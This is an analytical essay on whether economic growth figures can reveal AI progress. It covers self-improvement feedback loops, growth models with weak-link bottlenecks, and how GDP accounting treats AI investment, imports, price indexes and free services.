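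A loop below the threshold can still amplify an outside increase in research. At 9% a point, the product is about 0.6, and if it stayed there, the increase would eventually have about two and a half times its direct effect. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a related conclusion using a "reproduction number" like the one epidemiologists use for diseases: rapid progress can happen without self-amplification, which can begin before anyone sees progress speed up.

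The acceleration could also be short. If training depends on two processes that use equal compute, and AI can improve only one of them, overall efficiency can at most double, even if that process ends up needing no compute at all. AI may also become much better at tasks with answers that are easy to check, such as speeding up code, but improve little at the rest of the economy's work. Cunningham and colleagues consider this narrow kind of acceleration more likely in the near term.

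A self-sustaining acceleration would make every measure of outside resources a bad guide to AI progress. AI could improve faster and faster while output grew by 3% and the number of chips stayed the same. Forecasters would need to know how much research AI is doing inside the companies, and there is little public evidence of that. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports one measurable sign from the code behind OpenAI's Codex, a programming tool. Contributors merged very demanding pieces of work on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. In November 2026, METR published an independent assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Globaia, the estimate is subjective, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

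## Do more capable systems raise production?

Better AI raises output only if people can use it to produce more goods and services. In economists' models, the effect ranges from almost nothing to an economy that doubles every year. The models differ mainly in whether any tasks will remain that AI can't do, and in how much those tasks hold back everything else.

### AI as extra workers

In *Taking AGI Literally* (2026), the economist Tom Cunningham makes the simplest case for extreme growth. He assumes that AI can do every task a person can do, including physical work through robots, so each AGI counts as one more worker. In his scenario, the United States starts with 100 million AGIs, about one for every H100-equivalent he expects to exist in 2030, and their number doubles every year.

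He uses a standard production function in which labour receives two thirds of income:

Y = A · L^(2/3) · K^(1/3)

The table adds 170 million human workers and holds capital and technology fixed.

| Year | AGIs (millions) | All workers (millions) | Growth of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 270 | |
| 1 | 200 | 370 | 23% |
| 2 | 400 | 570 | 33% |
| 3 | 800 | 970 | 43% |
| 4 | 1,600 | 1,770 | 49% |

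If labour doubles every year, output growth approaches 59% a year, because each doubling multiplies output by 2^(2/3). (Cunningham's draft gives a third, which is too low for this formula.) Growth then rises further as people invest part of the extra output in machines. Once capital also doubles every year, output does too. Cunningham expects technology to improve faster as well, because the number of researchers would double every year.

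He argues that slow adoption would make little difference. If businesses closed only 3.5% of the gap between actual and potential output each year, a fixed gap would take 20 years to halve. But if potential output doubled every year, actual output would still grow by 3.5% in the first year, 10% in the second, 21% in the third and 56% in the fifth. This assumes that businesses can keep closing the same fraction of a growing gap. People who expect slow adoption doubt that businesses could add more than half of the existing economy in twelve months, as they would have to in the fifth year.

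Cunningham contrasts his result with a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, which asked experts about a scenario in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The experts thought growth between 2025 and 2050 would be only about 1.5 percentage points higher in this scenario than if AI progressed slowly. Either they expect something to severely limit growth, or they didn't take the scenario literally.

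### When some tasks still need people

Suppose that a company has two equally important tasks, drafting documents and visiting customers. AI takes over the drafting and does ten times as much of it, while the number of visits stays the same. The effect on output depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which here measures how well more of one task can make up for a shortage of the other:

output = (½ · D^r + ½ · V^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

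D is drafting, V is visits, and both start at 1. D then rises to 10 while V stays at 1. If the tasks are perfect substitutes, r is 1 and output is the average of 10 and 1, or 5.5. If σ is 0.5, r is −1 and output is 1/(0.05 + 0.5), or about 1.8.

| Elasticity of substitution | AI 10 times as productive | AI 100 times as productive | AI infinitely productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes | 5.5 | 50.5 | No limit |
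| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 1.34 | 1.35 | 1.35 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, output can at most double, however good AI gets at drafting. If the people who used to draft documents visit customers instead, and this doubles the number of visits, output can rise at most fourfold.

This makes output a poor measure of AI progress. When AI goes from 10 to 100 times as productive, output rises by only 9% if the elasticity is 0.5, and by 0.2% if it is 0.3. A forecaster who saw only the company's output would conclude that AI had almost stopped improving.

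### Jones and Tonetti's weak links

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this idea to the whole economy in 2019. In their model, machines gradually take over tasks, but the tasks that remain can keep growth at ordinary rates. If AI takes over every task in both production and research, growth can explode.

In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Charles Jones and Tonetti (2026) try to quantify this. They call the scarce tasks "weak links" because these tasks limit total output, and they set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3. One reason is that estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour are almost always below 1, and in their model the elasticity between tasks is lower still. They also point to the share of American business income that goes to computers, which has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0% since 2000. Computing power grew enormously in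 that time, but its price fell even faster, as one would expect if computers can't do the scarce tasks.

With a low elasticity, even infinite productivity has modest effects. If a set of tasks accounts for a share s of GDP, making those tasks infinitely productive multiplies output by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software is about 2% of American GDP, so infinite software would add less than 1% to output if the elasticity of substitution is 0.3, and 2% if it is 0.5. Jones and Tonetti also suppose that AI becomes infinitely productive at cognitive work worth a third of GDP. Output then rises by just under a fifth at an elasticity of 0.3, rises by half at 0.5, and more than triples at 0.75. The elasticity therefore matters more than any plausible disagreement about how good AI will become at the work.

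Jones and Tonetti's account of past growth explains why automation might still speed up growth. A company hands a task to machines when they become as cheap as workers, so it saves nothing at first. It gains afterwards because machines improve faster than people do. Jones and Tonetti estimate that in American private business, machines have improved faster by at least 3.6 percentage points a year. They also estimate that if companies had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity since then would not have happened.

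That estimate is shaky because nobody has a record of which tasks companies automated when. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool instead, and they call the measurement "heroic". The tool estimated that 33% of tasks were automated in 1950 and 81% in 2023. If automation went half as fast as that, their estimate of the machines' advantage in private business falls from 3.6 points to 0.1.

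### How fast could growth accelerate?

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. New ideas make machines better, and companies automate more tasks. Output rises and pays for more research, which produces more ideas. They run two versions of this loop.

In the first scenario, AI continues the historical pattern. Growth in income per person rises from 2% to only about 2.5% by 2075, and in 2060 people are just 13% richer than they would have been with constant 2% growth. In the second, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and nearly reaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. Jones (2026) raises the 2040 growth figure to 13% in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the slides for a talk in May.

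Whether growth eventually explodes depends on a number they call Φ, which is roughly

Φ ≈ (yearly improvement of workers + automation rate/(1 − σ)) / growth of total output

The automation rate is the share of people's remaining tasks that machines take over each year. Growth explodes if Φ, which rises with this rate, is above 1. In the historical version, the rate is 1.7% and Φ is (0.5 + 1.7/0.7)/3, or about 1. In the fast version, the rate is 4% and Φ is about 2.

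So the historical version is very close to the border. With an elasticity of 0.5 and the other numbers unchanged, Φ would be 1.3 and growth would explode in this version too. Nobody knows the elasticity well enough to say which side of the border we are on. The forecast for the next few decades is less sensitive to the elasticity, because growth changes slowly when Φ is near 1.

Long-run growth also depends on whether people keep any essential tasks. If 5% of tasks can never be automated, infinite productivity in the other 95% raises output about 3.6-fold. Growth then falls to the rate at which people themselves improve, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.5% a year. If machines eventually take over every task, growth explodes. In the historical version, these futures look the same for the next 75 years, so a forecaster could not tell from growth figures whether the economy was heading for stagnation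 or explosion.

### Removing the last weak link

Cunningham's reply to the weak-links argument is that a bottleneck means AGI has not arrived yet. If some essential task still needs a person, AI can't do everything a person can do. Jones and Tonetti's model has the same implication, because growth explodes once machines have taken over every task. They disagree with Cunningham mainly about how long that will take.

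In his working paper, Jones argues that growth can't speed up much until AI has removed the vast majority of weak links, however quickly it improves at other tasks. He expects this to take decades, and gives the example of self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after teams raced them across a desert in 2005. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) finds this argument convincing. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) expects automation to come sooner and growth to reach at least 30% by 2040.

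Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, has more specific objections to Jones and Tonetti's model:

- Each new idea improves machines at every task. In reality, companies have a strong incentive to aim research at whatever task is holding them back.
- The model has only one stock of ideas, so AI can't speed up AI research in particular.
- Its numbers come from decades of data in which hardly any machine resembled a general-purpose worker. Coey suggests adding digital workers, whose number could grow with investment in AI.

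The first objection seems the strongest. If drafting becomes free and visiting customers becomes the bottleneck, the company will pay a lot for anything that reduces the need for visits. That should make weak links disappear faster than in the model, although money won't help with a task that nobody knows how to automate. More complicated models also allow fast growth. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes one in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances quickly enough.

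Erdil and Besiroglu's 2023 review gives three main reasons to expect explosive growth if AI can broadly replace workers:

1. Labour would become accumulable again, in Davidson's sense, because extra output could buy extra AI workers.
2. The AI workforce could grow very quickly, because companies can manufacture chips much faster than people can raise children.
3. Automating many tasks within a short period would raise output a lot even if no further growth followed.

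They then consider nine counterarguments, including regulation, production bottlenecks, slow automation and the difficulty of making AI do what people want. They think most are unlikely to be decisive. But they conclude only that explosive growth is plausible, because they can't rule out strict regulation or severe physical bottlenecks, and don't know how quickly automation would happen or how much superhuman ability would be worth.

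That conclusion seems right. The case for explosive growth is strong if AI and robots can do everything at a reasonable price. But "everything" includes building power stations and caring for patients, so success at office work is not enough.

### When output follows compute

In some models, compute and output eventually become nearly the same measure. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, supposes that enough compute can replace any kind of human work. He separates bottleneck work, such as producing energy, from supplementary work, such as arts and crafts, which the economy can do without and still keep growing. As compute becomes abundant, AI takes on all the bottleneck work. People may still do some of it, but the economy no longer depends on them. In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, output is then

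Y = A · (Q + H)

where Q is the available compute and H is the compute it would take to replace all human workers. The sum has a simple consequence for forecasters. The table shows what happens when compute triples, if one unit of compute can replace the same amount of any kind of work.

| Compute before it triples, as a share of H | Rise in output |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 10% | 18% |
| 100% | 100% |
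| 1,000% | 182% |

At first, compute can triple while output barely grows. Once AI does most of the work, output grows almost as fast as compute, so either can serve as a measure of progress. Restrepo's result applies to that later stage, so it doesn't justify using today's compute growth to predict next year's GDP.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, similarly think that after full automation, growth could rise towards the pace at which computing power accumulates, which they put at 20–30% a year. That figure covers general-purpose computers and robots, which they expect output to follow. AI compute in the United States has grown faster, about threefold (200%) a year. They also assume that energy and other hardware won't run short.

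Full automation leads to an explosion in Jones and Tonetti's model but not in Restrepo's, mostly because Restrepo takes the growth of compute as given. Suppose instead that people always spend the same share of output on compute. If output is proportional to compute, twice as much compute pays for twice as many new chips. With chips of constant quality, growth would be steady. But if each dollar buys 1.4 times as much compute every year, growth of 20% in one year becomes 28% in the next, then 39% and 55%. (This ignores old chips wearing out.)

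In *Discussion*, a response to Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that compute will grow so freely. They note that the quality-adjusted price of ordinary processors fell by 48% a year in 1994–2004 but by only 8% a year in 2008–2013. AI chips have kept improving for longer, but they face the same physical limits. Limited supplies of rare minerals could also hold back growth, even if AI does all the work. And people may still be cheaper than AI for tasks that AI can do. They cite an estimate that, in computer vision, people would remain cheaper for many tasks for decades, even if the cost of automating them halved every year.

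Physical work could again weaken the link between compute and output. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds essential physical tasks that compute cannot do to Restrepo's model, and finds that people then remain necessary. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) predicts that physical capital will become the new bottleneck once cognitive work is no longer scarce. If so, the number of robots and factories would predict output better than the number of chips.

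### Why forecasts differ so much

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects 14 forecasts from March 2023 to September 2025. Their estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth range from 0.07 to 30 percentage points. Some forecasts are for total factor productivity and others are for GDP, so they aren't fully comparable, but this difference explains very little of the gap.

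The lowest estimate comes from Daron Acemoglu. He estimates that AI could affect 20% of American tasks and that companies could profitably automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. Labour costs for these tasks would fall by an estimated 27%. Multiplying these figures and allowing for costs other than labour, he gets a productivity gain of at most 0.71% over the whole decade.

Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek use much the same arithmetic as Acemoglu with different inputs. They assume that AI makes cognitive workers 30% more productive and that cognitive work is 60% of the economy. This gives a gain of 18%, about 25 times Acemoglu's figure, before they add the effect of faster innovation. The saving per task is similar in both forecasts, so the difference comes mainly from how much of the economy AI affects.

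Acemoglu's 23% figure comes from the same study of computer vision that Thompson and colleagues cite, so it is a poor guide to AI that writes software and reads contracts. But the 30% figure isn't firmly grounded either, because it is a guess about how much more productive people would become at all cognitive work.

The highest forecasts assume that automation will go much further. Korinek and Suh get growth of about 18% a year if AI can do all work within 20 years. Epoch AI's GATE model predicts 30% growth by 2035 with its default settings, but its lead author, Ege Erdil, says he doesn't personally expect that. Most of the low forecasts estimate the effects of existing kinds of AI over about a decade. Acemoglu's forecast and GATE's could therefore both follow correctly from their assumptions.

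### Evidence from companies and the economy

Software is a good place to look for bottlenecks, because AI is unusually good at writing it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%.

The two-task formula fits these numbers if the elasticity is 0.5 and coding was a bit more than a third of the work needed for a release. In that case, even infinitely fast coding would raise releases by less than 60%. The formula also fits if the elasticity is 0.3 and coding was about half of the work. But the extra code could have been less useful, so the finding suggests bottlenecks without showing how severe they are. Releases are an imperfect measure of output too, since one good program can be worth more than a hundred bad ones.

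The effect is harder to see in the economy as a whole. Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Board found only a small effect on American productivity growth so far. Slow adoption explains part of this. Fewer than 5% of American firms were using AI in early 2024, according to the OECD forecast in Cunningham's collection. A European Central Bank paper in the same collection reports that 75% of large firms in the euro area used AI, but fewer than a quarter of employees used it regularly. Counting firms can therefore make AI seem much more widespread than it is in daily work. Goldman Sachs estimates that productivity booms have typically started about 20 years after a technology's original breakthrough, when around half of businesses had adopted it.

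The early dip while businesses reorganise is part of what Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson call the "productivity J-curve". *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) explains that some of the spending behind this dip is investment that official statistics miss at first.

### What ordinary growth says about capability

World growth of about 3% therefore means different things under different models.

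| Model | What ordinary growth implies about AI |
|---|---|
| AI as extra workers | It can't yet do most work at a competitive price, or there is too little compute to run many copies |
| Weak links | Important tasks still need people, but AI may already be extremely good at the rest |
| Output follows compute | Bottleneck work still needs people, or AI compute is small compared with the human workforce |
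| Slow adoption | AI was not widely useful some years ago, which says little about the newest systems |

Ordinary economic growth is good evidence that cheap AI is not yet doing most of the world's work, but we can infer little from it about how capable the best system is.

In the fast version of Jones and Tonetti's simulation, growth in income per person starts above 4% in 2020 and passes 6% by 2030. The IMF expects total American output to grow by only 2.3% in 2026, so the economy is much closer to the historical version. However, Jones and Tonetti present the two versions as extremes, and faster automation could still begin later than their simulation assumes.

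## Do the national accounts record what AI produces?

Inferences about AI from ordinary economic growth also rely on the assumption that a large amount of AI output would show up in the growth figures. The national accounts record spending on AI quickly, but they are much worse at recording how AI benefits its users.

### A data centre in the accounts

Suppose an American company builds a data centre for $100 billion, of which $60 billion pays for imported chips. Statisticians add $100 billion to investment and subtract $60 billion for imports. GDP is therefore $40 billion higher, or about 0.13%, in the year of construction, before the data centre has run any models.

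The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Advance Estimate), 4th Quarter and Year 2025* (2026) calls imports "a subtraction in the calculation of GDP". Statisticians subtract them because investment includes everything the company bought, wherever it was made, not because imports make the country poorer. Gross world product still includes the chips because they are another country's output, so a forecaster who watches the world economy would see the full $100 billion.

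Growth depends on the change from one year to the next, so building an identical data centre the following year adds nothing to growth. If the company builds nothing that year, GDP falls by $40 billion unless sales of AI services make up the difference.

Whether GDP counts AI services directly depends on who buys them and for what purpose. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) describe the possible cases in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*. A foreign company's use of an American data centre is an export, and OpenAI's rental of servers to train a model is investment in research. Both count toward GDP directly, as does a household's chatbot subscription. AI services that a domestic company buys to make something else are an intermediate input, so GDP does not count them separately.

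If a law firm that sells $100 million of services a year starts to pay $10 million for AI, its value added falls from $100 million to $90 million and the AI company's rises by $10 million, ignoring other inputs, so GDP doesn't change. GDP rises only if the firm produces more, or if lawyers it no longer needs produce something elsewhere.

Even then, the statistics can miss an increase in output. Suppose the firm uses AI to review twice as many contracts for the same $100 million. Its real output has doubled, but the accounts show this only if the price index reflects that reviewing a contract now costs half as much. An index based on lawyers' hourly fees would miss that change. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a research note from the Federal Reserve Board, warns that agencies often infer the output of services from revenue, so falling prices can distort their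 estimates.

Carpinelli and her colleagues at the Bank of Italy still expect AI services to show up in GDP soon. A rack of AI servers costs about $4.5 million to install and only about $0.2 million a year to run, and it rents for $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year. If new data centres stay full at those prices, their yearly sales would roughly equal the investment that built them. The weak point is the assumption, made without data, that final users buy a large share of these services. Korinek and McKelvey say that most AI production is an intermediate good under standard accounting. The two views differ less than they seem to, because training may use half of all AI compute and counts as investment, not as an intermediate good. But training is also an input to better AI, so including it adds little information about what AI produces for everyone else.

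### How much did AI add to American growth?

The economist Jason Furman calculated that information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of American growth in the first half of 2025. Without them, growth would have been 0.1% a year (Fortune, 2025). Jan Hatzius, the chief economist of Goldman Sachs, said AI investment contributed "basically zero" to growth in 2025, according to TechRadar's *'Basically zero'*.

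Imports explain a lot of this disagreement. Carpinelli and colleagues find that technology investment contributed more than one percentage point to growth in the first quarter of 2025, but only about 0.3 points after subtracting technology imports. The adjusted figures for the next two quarters are 0.6 and 0.2 points. They put the average contribution over the nine months at around 20% of growth, though their rounded quarterly figures imply about 15%.

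Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports that Soto, Thieu and Allen attribute 0.73 percentage points of the 2.1% US GDP growth in the first quarter of 2026 to AI investment, after allowing for imports. The contribution would have been nearly 1.2 points without the 0.45 points subtracted for net imports of computers and parts. Econbrowser's *AI Capex and Accounting for US GDP Growth* (2026) gives the same economists' estimate as 0.63 points of 1.6% growth, and revisions to the GDP data may account for the difference. Knightley's *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?* (2026), written for the bank ING, does a similar calculation for the year to the second quarter of 2026.

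| Estimate | Period | Before subtracting imports | After subtracting imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furman | First half of 2025 | 92% of growth | |
| Carpinelli and colleagues | First quarter of 2025 | More than 1 point | 0.3 points |
| Hatzius | 2025 | | "Basically zero" |
| Soto and colleagues | First quarter of 2026 | Nearly 1.2 points | 0.73 points (35% of growth) |
| Knightley | Year to second quarter of 2026 | 44–50% of growth | 36% of growth |

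Most of the rest depends on what economists count as AI. The accounts have no line for it, so they must choose among broader categories, the widest of which includes photocopiers and medical instruments. Whether to include software matters more, because Americans invest about three times as much in software as in computer hardware, and hardware makes up most of the imports that are subtracted. The estimated contribution is large even after subtracting imports if all software counts as AI, but may be close to zero if only servers do.

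Subtracting imports can also make AI's contribution look too small. Computers waiting in a warehouse count as additions to inventories, and imports of computers grew at an annual rate of 236% in the first quarter of 2025, when companies were stocking up ahead of tariffs. An economist who subtracts those imports from equipment investment but leaves out inventories will make this error for that quarter.

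Official figures may leave out some AI investment. In an earlier analysis described by Fortune (2025), Goldman Sachs estimated that AI had added about $160 billion to the American economy since 2022, but that measured GDP included only $45 billion of it. Carpinelli and her colleagues suggest that statisticians might mistake some servers for intermediate inputs, or miss some of the income that American chip designers earn on chips made abroad.

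I think the import-adjusted estimates of about a third of growth in 2026 are the most useful, although they probably include some ordinary software. Furman's 92% is correct, but it measures where spending grew. None of these figures measures how fast the economy would have grown without AI. According to Knightley, business investment outside technology fell year on year for six quarters in a row while technology investment boomed. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, reports that data centres were also squeezing out home building. Without the AI boom, some of the money and workers would have gone to those industries.

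### Mistaking spending on AI for its effects

Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned to invest $315 billion more in 2026 than in 2025, an increase equal to about 1% of American GDP. If they invested it all in the United States and 60% went on imported hardware, it would add about 0.4 percentage points to growth, even if every model trained in the new data centres turned out to be useless. If the companies held their spending at the new level the next year, its contribution to growth would fall to zero, even if the models got much better.

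The 3.4% US growth first reported for the third quarter of 2026 can confuse a forecaster. Investment in information-processing equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4%, according to Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter on strong* (2026). This investment is good evidence that companies expect AI to be valuable, but not that it already makes other businesses more productive.

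AI can also raise consumer spending through share prices, before it does much work for consumers. Knightley cites bank data showing that only 2–3% of American households pay for AI tools, typically $20–30 a month. He estimates that the rise in share prices since ChatGPT appeared has had a much bigger effect, leading richer shareholders to spend an extra $144 billion a year, or about 0.44% of GDP. A fall in AI share prices could reverse that increase even if the technology didn't change.

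Productivity is a better place to look for AI's effects. The San Francisco Fed's *Can AI Optimism Raise Inflation?* reports that total factor productivity has grown by 1.11% a year since ChatGPT's release, slightly below the historical average of 1.23%. Growth slowed to 0.32% over the four quarters of 2025. The paper also compares industries by their exposure to AI. Productivity grew faster in the most exposed industries, but it had done so for a long time, and the gap has not clearly widened.

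### When a product becomes almost free

Real GDP combines thousands of products into one figure, and the method of combining them strongly affects that figure when one product improves much faster than the rest. AI researcher John Wentworth argues in *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* (2021) that real GDP mostly tracks the goods that technology has changed least.

His example is an economy that produces 3 units of apples and 3 of brass, each at $1 a unit. Someone then discovers a better way to make brass. Its price falls to 10 cents and its output rises to 15 units, while the price and output of apples stay the same. At the old prices, the economy's output triples, from $6 to $18. At the new prices, it rises only 36%, from $3.30 to $4.50, because each additional unit of brass is valued at just 10 cents.

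Wentworth's calculation uses the prices of a single year, but the BEA abandoned that method in 1996. It now takes the geometric mean of growth at the old prices and growth at the new ones:

√(3 × 1.36) ≈ 2.02

Output therefore grows by 102%. The BEA does this for each pair of neighbouring periods and multiplies the results, which is why economists call it a chained index. A commenter on Wentworth's post quotes the BEA as saying it made the change because growth estimates had depended heavily on an arbitrary choice of base year, especially once computer prices began to fall sharply.

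Chaining reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The table continues the example, with the price of brass falling tenfold and its output rising fivefold every year.

| Year | Brass produced (units) | Brass's share of spending the year before | Growth of real output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 50% | 102% |
| 2 | 75 | 33% | 67% |
| 4 | 1,875 | 11% | 23% |
| 6 | 46,875 | 3% | 7% |
| 8 | 1,171,875 | 0.8% | 2% |

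Brass improves as fast in the eighth year as in the first, but by then it hardly affects total output. Real output still rises more than sevenfold over the eight years because of the gains in the early years. If brass had started at 1% of spending, its progress would raise total output by only about 4.5%, however long it continued.

Some commenters think this is how it should be. In 1960 people used scarce transistors for things like planning space flights, while today many are used to play videos, so an extra transistor is worth far less. One commenter gives the example of wine made in 2058, which nobody can buy now at any price but which will be fairly cheap in 2058. That is an infinite improvement in one product, but it won't make anyone much better off.

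This is a good defence of GDP as a measure of small changes in welfare. It doesn't help someone who wants to use GDP to track technology, and Wentworth is interested in that second use. He concludes that smooth growth in the past tells us almost nothing about whether AI progress will be smooth, because the index will always shift towards whatever AI hasn't made cheap. (He mentions paintings by old masters, which is a poor example, since nobody produces them and reselling one adds only the dealer's fee to GDP. Housing or nursing would be better.)

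But Wentworth's argument doesn't currently fit AI as a whole. Brass loses weight because its price falls faster than its output rises, so people spend less on it. But spending on AI compute has multiplied as a share of American GDP. So AI is gaining weight, and will keep gaining it as long as customers respond to lower prices by spending more. The effect Wentworth describes is more likely for tasks that AI makes almost free, such as simple translation.

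### New goods after full automation

The economist Philip Trammell argues that measured growth could stay low even if machines did all the work. This effect arises when people become rich enough to buy new things that used to be far too expensive. Unlike a bottleneck in production, it doesn't require a task that still needs people.

Here is a simple version with made-up numbers. After full automation, the output of everything people buy today grows by 50% a year. People soon have plenty of it, and they come to spend 95% of their income on a new product, such as personalised treatments that slow ageing. Machines make that too, but its output grows by only 2% a year. Total growth is roughly

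0.05 × 50% + 0.95 × 2% = 4.4%

Output of the new product could also grow quickly, in which case GDP would too, so full automation could raise measured growth or leave it low. Growth would stay low only if the things people most want were hard to produce in quantity even with an unlimited supply of machine workers. That seems possible for a while, but the same machines would presumably be working on that problem. Still, AI could be doing everything even if Christiano's four-year doubling had not happened.

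Wentworth suggests that valuing future output at today's prices would better show how strange the future will look. Trammell disagrees, and imagines that someone invents a car that runs on caviar and finds a very cheap way to make caviar. At today's prices, the caviar in everyone's fuel tank would be worth a fortune, but the world would look much the same.

A chained index also misses the gain to consumers when a new product first becomes available. The index compares prices in two periods, and a product that nobody sold in the first period has no earlier price to compare. Korinek and McKelvey cite a 1999 estimate by the economist Jerry Hausman that American price statistics overstated telecommunications inflation by about 2.3 percentage points a year because they were slow to include mobile phones.

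Another commenter on Wentworth's post extends the point by imagining a pill that gives people 30 more years of healthy life. If the pill starts out expensive and gradually gets cheaper, GDP rises a lot. If it costs almost nothing from the first day, it adds little to GDP, and the decline of the old healthcare industry might make growth negative. An AI system sold at a very low price from the start could have the same effect on the industries it replaced.

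### The price of light

Statisticians try to account for improvements in existing products. With hedonic adjustment, they treat a computer as a bundle of characteristics, such as speed and memory, and estimate what the same bundle would have cost in another year. Conversable Economist notes that the American consumer price index for computers, adjusted this way, fell by about three quarters between 2005 and 2018, although the prices people paid for computers didn't fall by that much.

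*Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?* (Nordhaus, 1996), a history of lighting, shows how much an index can miss without such an adjustment. People buy candles, oil, lamps and electricity to get light, so Nordhaus calculated the price of 1,000 lumen-hours, a fixed amount of light, with each technology. To estimate the price in the ancient world, he burned sesame oil in a Roman lamp and measured its brightness.

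In 1800, 1,000 lumen-hours of light from tallow candles cost about 40 cents. In 1992, a compact fluorescent bulb provided the same amount for about an eighth of a cent, a more than 300-fold drop. Conventional price indexes for lighting rose three- to fivefold over the same period, so they overstated the rise in the price of light by a factor of about 900 to 1,600, or roughly 3.6% a year.

The error arose largely when people switched from one technology to another. An index that compares candles with the previous year's candles, and light bulbs with the previous year's bulbs, can miss how much people gained by replacing candles with bulbs. AI could cause a similar error in services. If a household pays a lawyer $500 to check a contract one year and uses a chatbot for $1 the next, an index that compares lawyers with lawyers and chatbots with chatbots may show no change in price.

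AI output is harder to measure than light, though, because advice has no standard unit like the lumen-hour. Korinek and McKelvey note that a quality-adjusted price decline of 20–30% a year is unusual in official statistics, even for fast-moving technology. Their own price index for AI inference falls far faster, but it depends on benchmark scores. The cautious official approach misses some real progress, while relying on benchmarks risks counting progress that isn't useful to anyone.

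Shortages can also make prices a misleading measure of technological progress. The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable* reports that computer prices rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter of 2026, after falling for decades. They rose because demand from data centres had outgrown supply, not because chips had become worse.

### What people get for free

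GDP leaves out the value that people get from a free chatbot, beyond whatever advertising or paid services bring in. Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and three co-authors proposed a measure called GDP-B in 2019 to include this kind of benefit (the B stands for benefits). In simplified form:

growth in GDP-B = growth in GDP + gains from free and new goods that GDP misses

To estimate the gains, researchers offer people money to give up a service for a month. They carry out some of the offers, so participants have a reason to answer honestly. If someone refuses $20 but accepts $50, the service is worth between $20 and $50 a month to them. Counting Facebook's value this way would have added 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points a year to American growth.

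Collis and Brynjolfsson applied the same idea to generative AI in a 2025 article for the Wall Street Journal. Users wanted $98 on average to give up the technology for a month. Across about 82 million American users, that comes to some $97 billion a year, or about 0.3% of GDP.

These estimates are useful for comparing one year with another, but they are unreliable as totals. In an earlier study, the median participant valued search engines at more than $17,000 a year. People could hardly have paid that much from their incomes, and asking what they would accept to lose something usually gives a higher figure than asking what they would pay to keep it. The answers also depend on the alternatives. Someone might give up one chatbot for $5 if another is available, but want much more to give up all of them.

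Another limitation of GDP-B for forecasters is that it includes what people gain from using AI at home but not what AI does inside companies, where the effects that matter most for explosive growth would begin.

### Investment that nobody records

The productivity J-curve, in which a new technology lowers measured productivity before raising it, comes from a 2021 paper by Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson. Companies have to train staff, redesign their work and collect data to use the technology. The national accounts mostly treat this spending as an ordinary cost, although much of it is investment.

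Suppose a company has 100 employees and sells $10 million of services a year. It assigns ten of them to reorganise its work around AI, and sales fall to $9 million. Measured productivity drops by 10%, although the ten employees have produced something valuable that statisticians don't record. Two years later, everyone is back at their usual work and sales reach $11.5 million. Measured productivity is 15% above its original level, but part of that gain is the return on the earlier, unrecorded investment.

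For computer hardware and software together, the 2021 paper estimated that the level of total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figures showed. Slow productivity growth since ChatGPT is therefore compatible with AI being very useful, but we would also see it if AI weren't, so the J-curve alone can't support optimism. Better evidence would be companies that have spent heavily on reorganising and now produce much more with the same staff.

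### Was past mismeasurement large?

American productivity growth slowed after 2004, just as smartphones, social media and online search spread, and some economists suspected that the statistics left out gains from these technologies.

In a 2016 paper for the Brookings Institution, David Byrne, John Fernald and Marshall Reinsdorf found little evidence that measurement errors explain the slowdown in productivity growth. Statisticians did underestimate improvements in computers and related equipment, but they had also done so before the slowdown. The United States produced more of that equipment domestically in the earlier period, so correcting the errors raises growth in output per hour more for 1995–2004 than for later years, which makes the slowdown look worse. Byrne and his colleagues argue that free services such as Facebook mostly improve people's leisure and don't show that businesses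 have become more productive.

Syverson reached the same conclusion in 2017 by asking how large the measurement errors would have to be to explain the slowdown. Without the slowdown, American output would have been at least $2.7 trillion a year higher by 2015. The largest estimate he found of the unmeasured benefits from the internet was less than a third of that. The slowdown also happened in dozens of countries, and it was no bigger in those that used or produced more information technology.

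These results are a strong reason not to assume that growth looks ordinary today because the national accounts miss an AI boom. The $97 billion that Collis and Brynjolfsson estimate is also far too small to turn 3% growth into anything like 30%.

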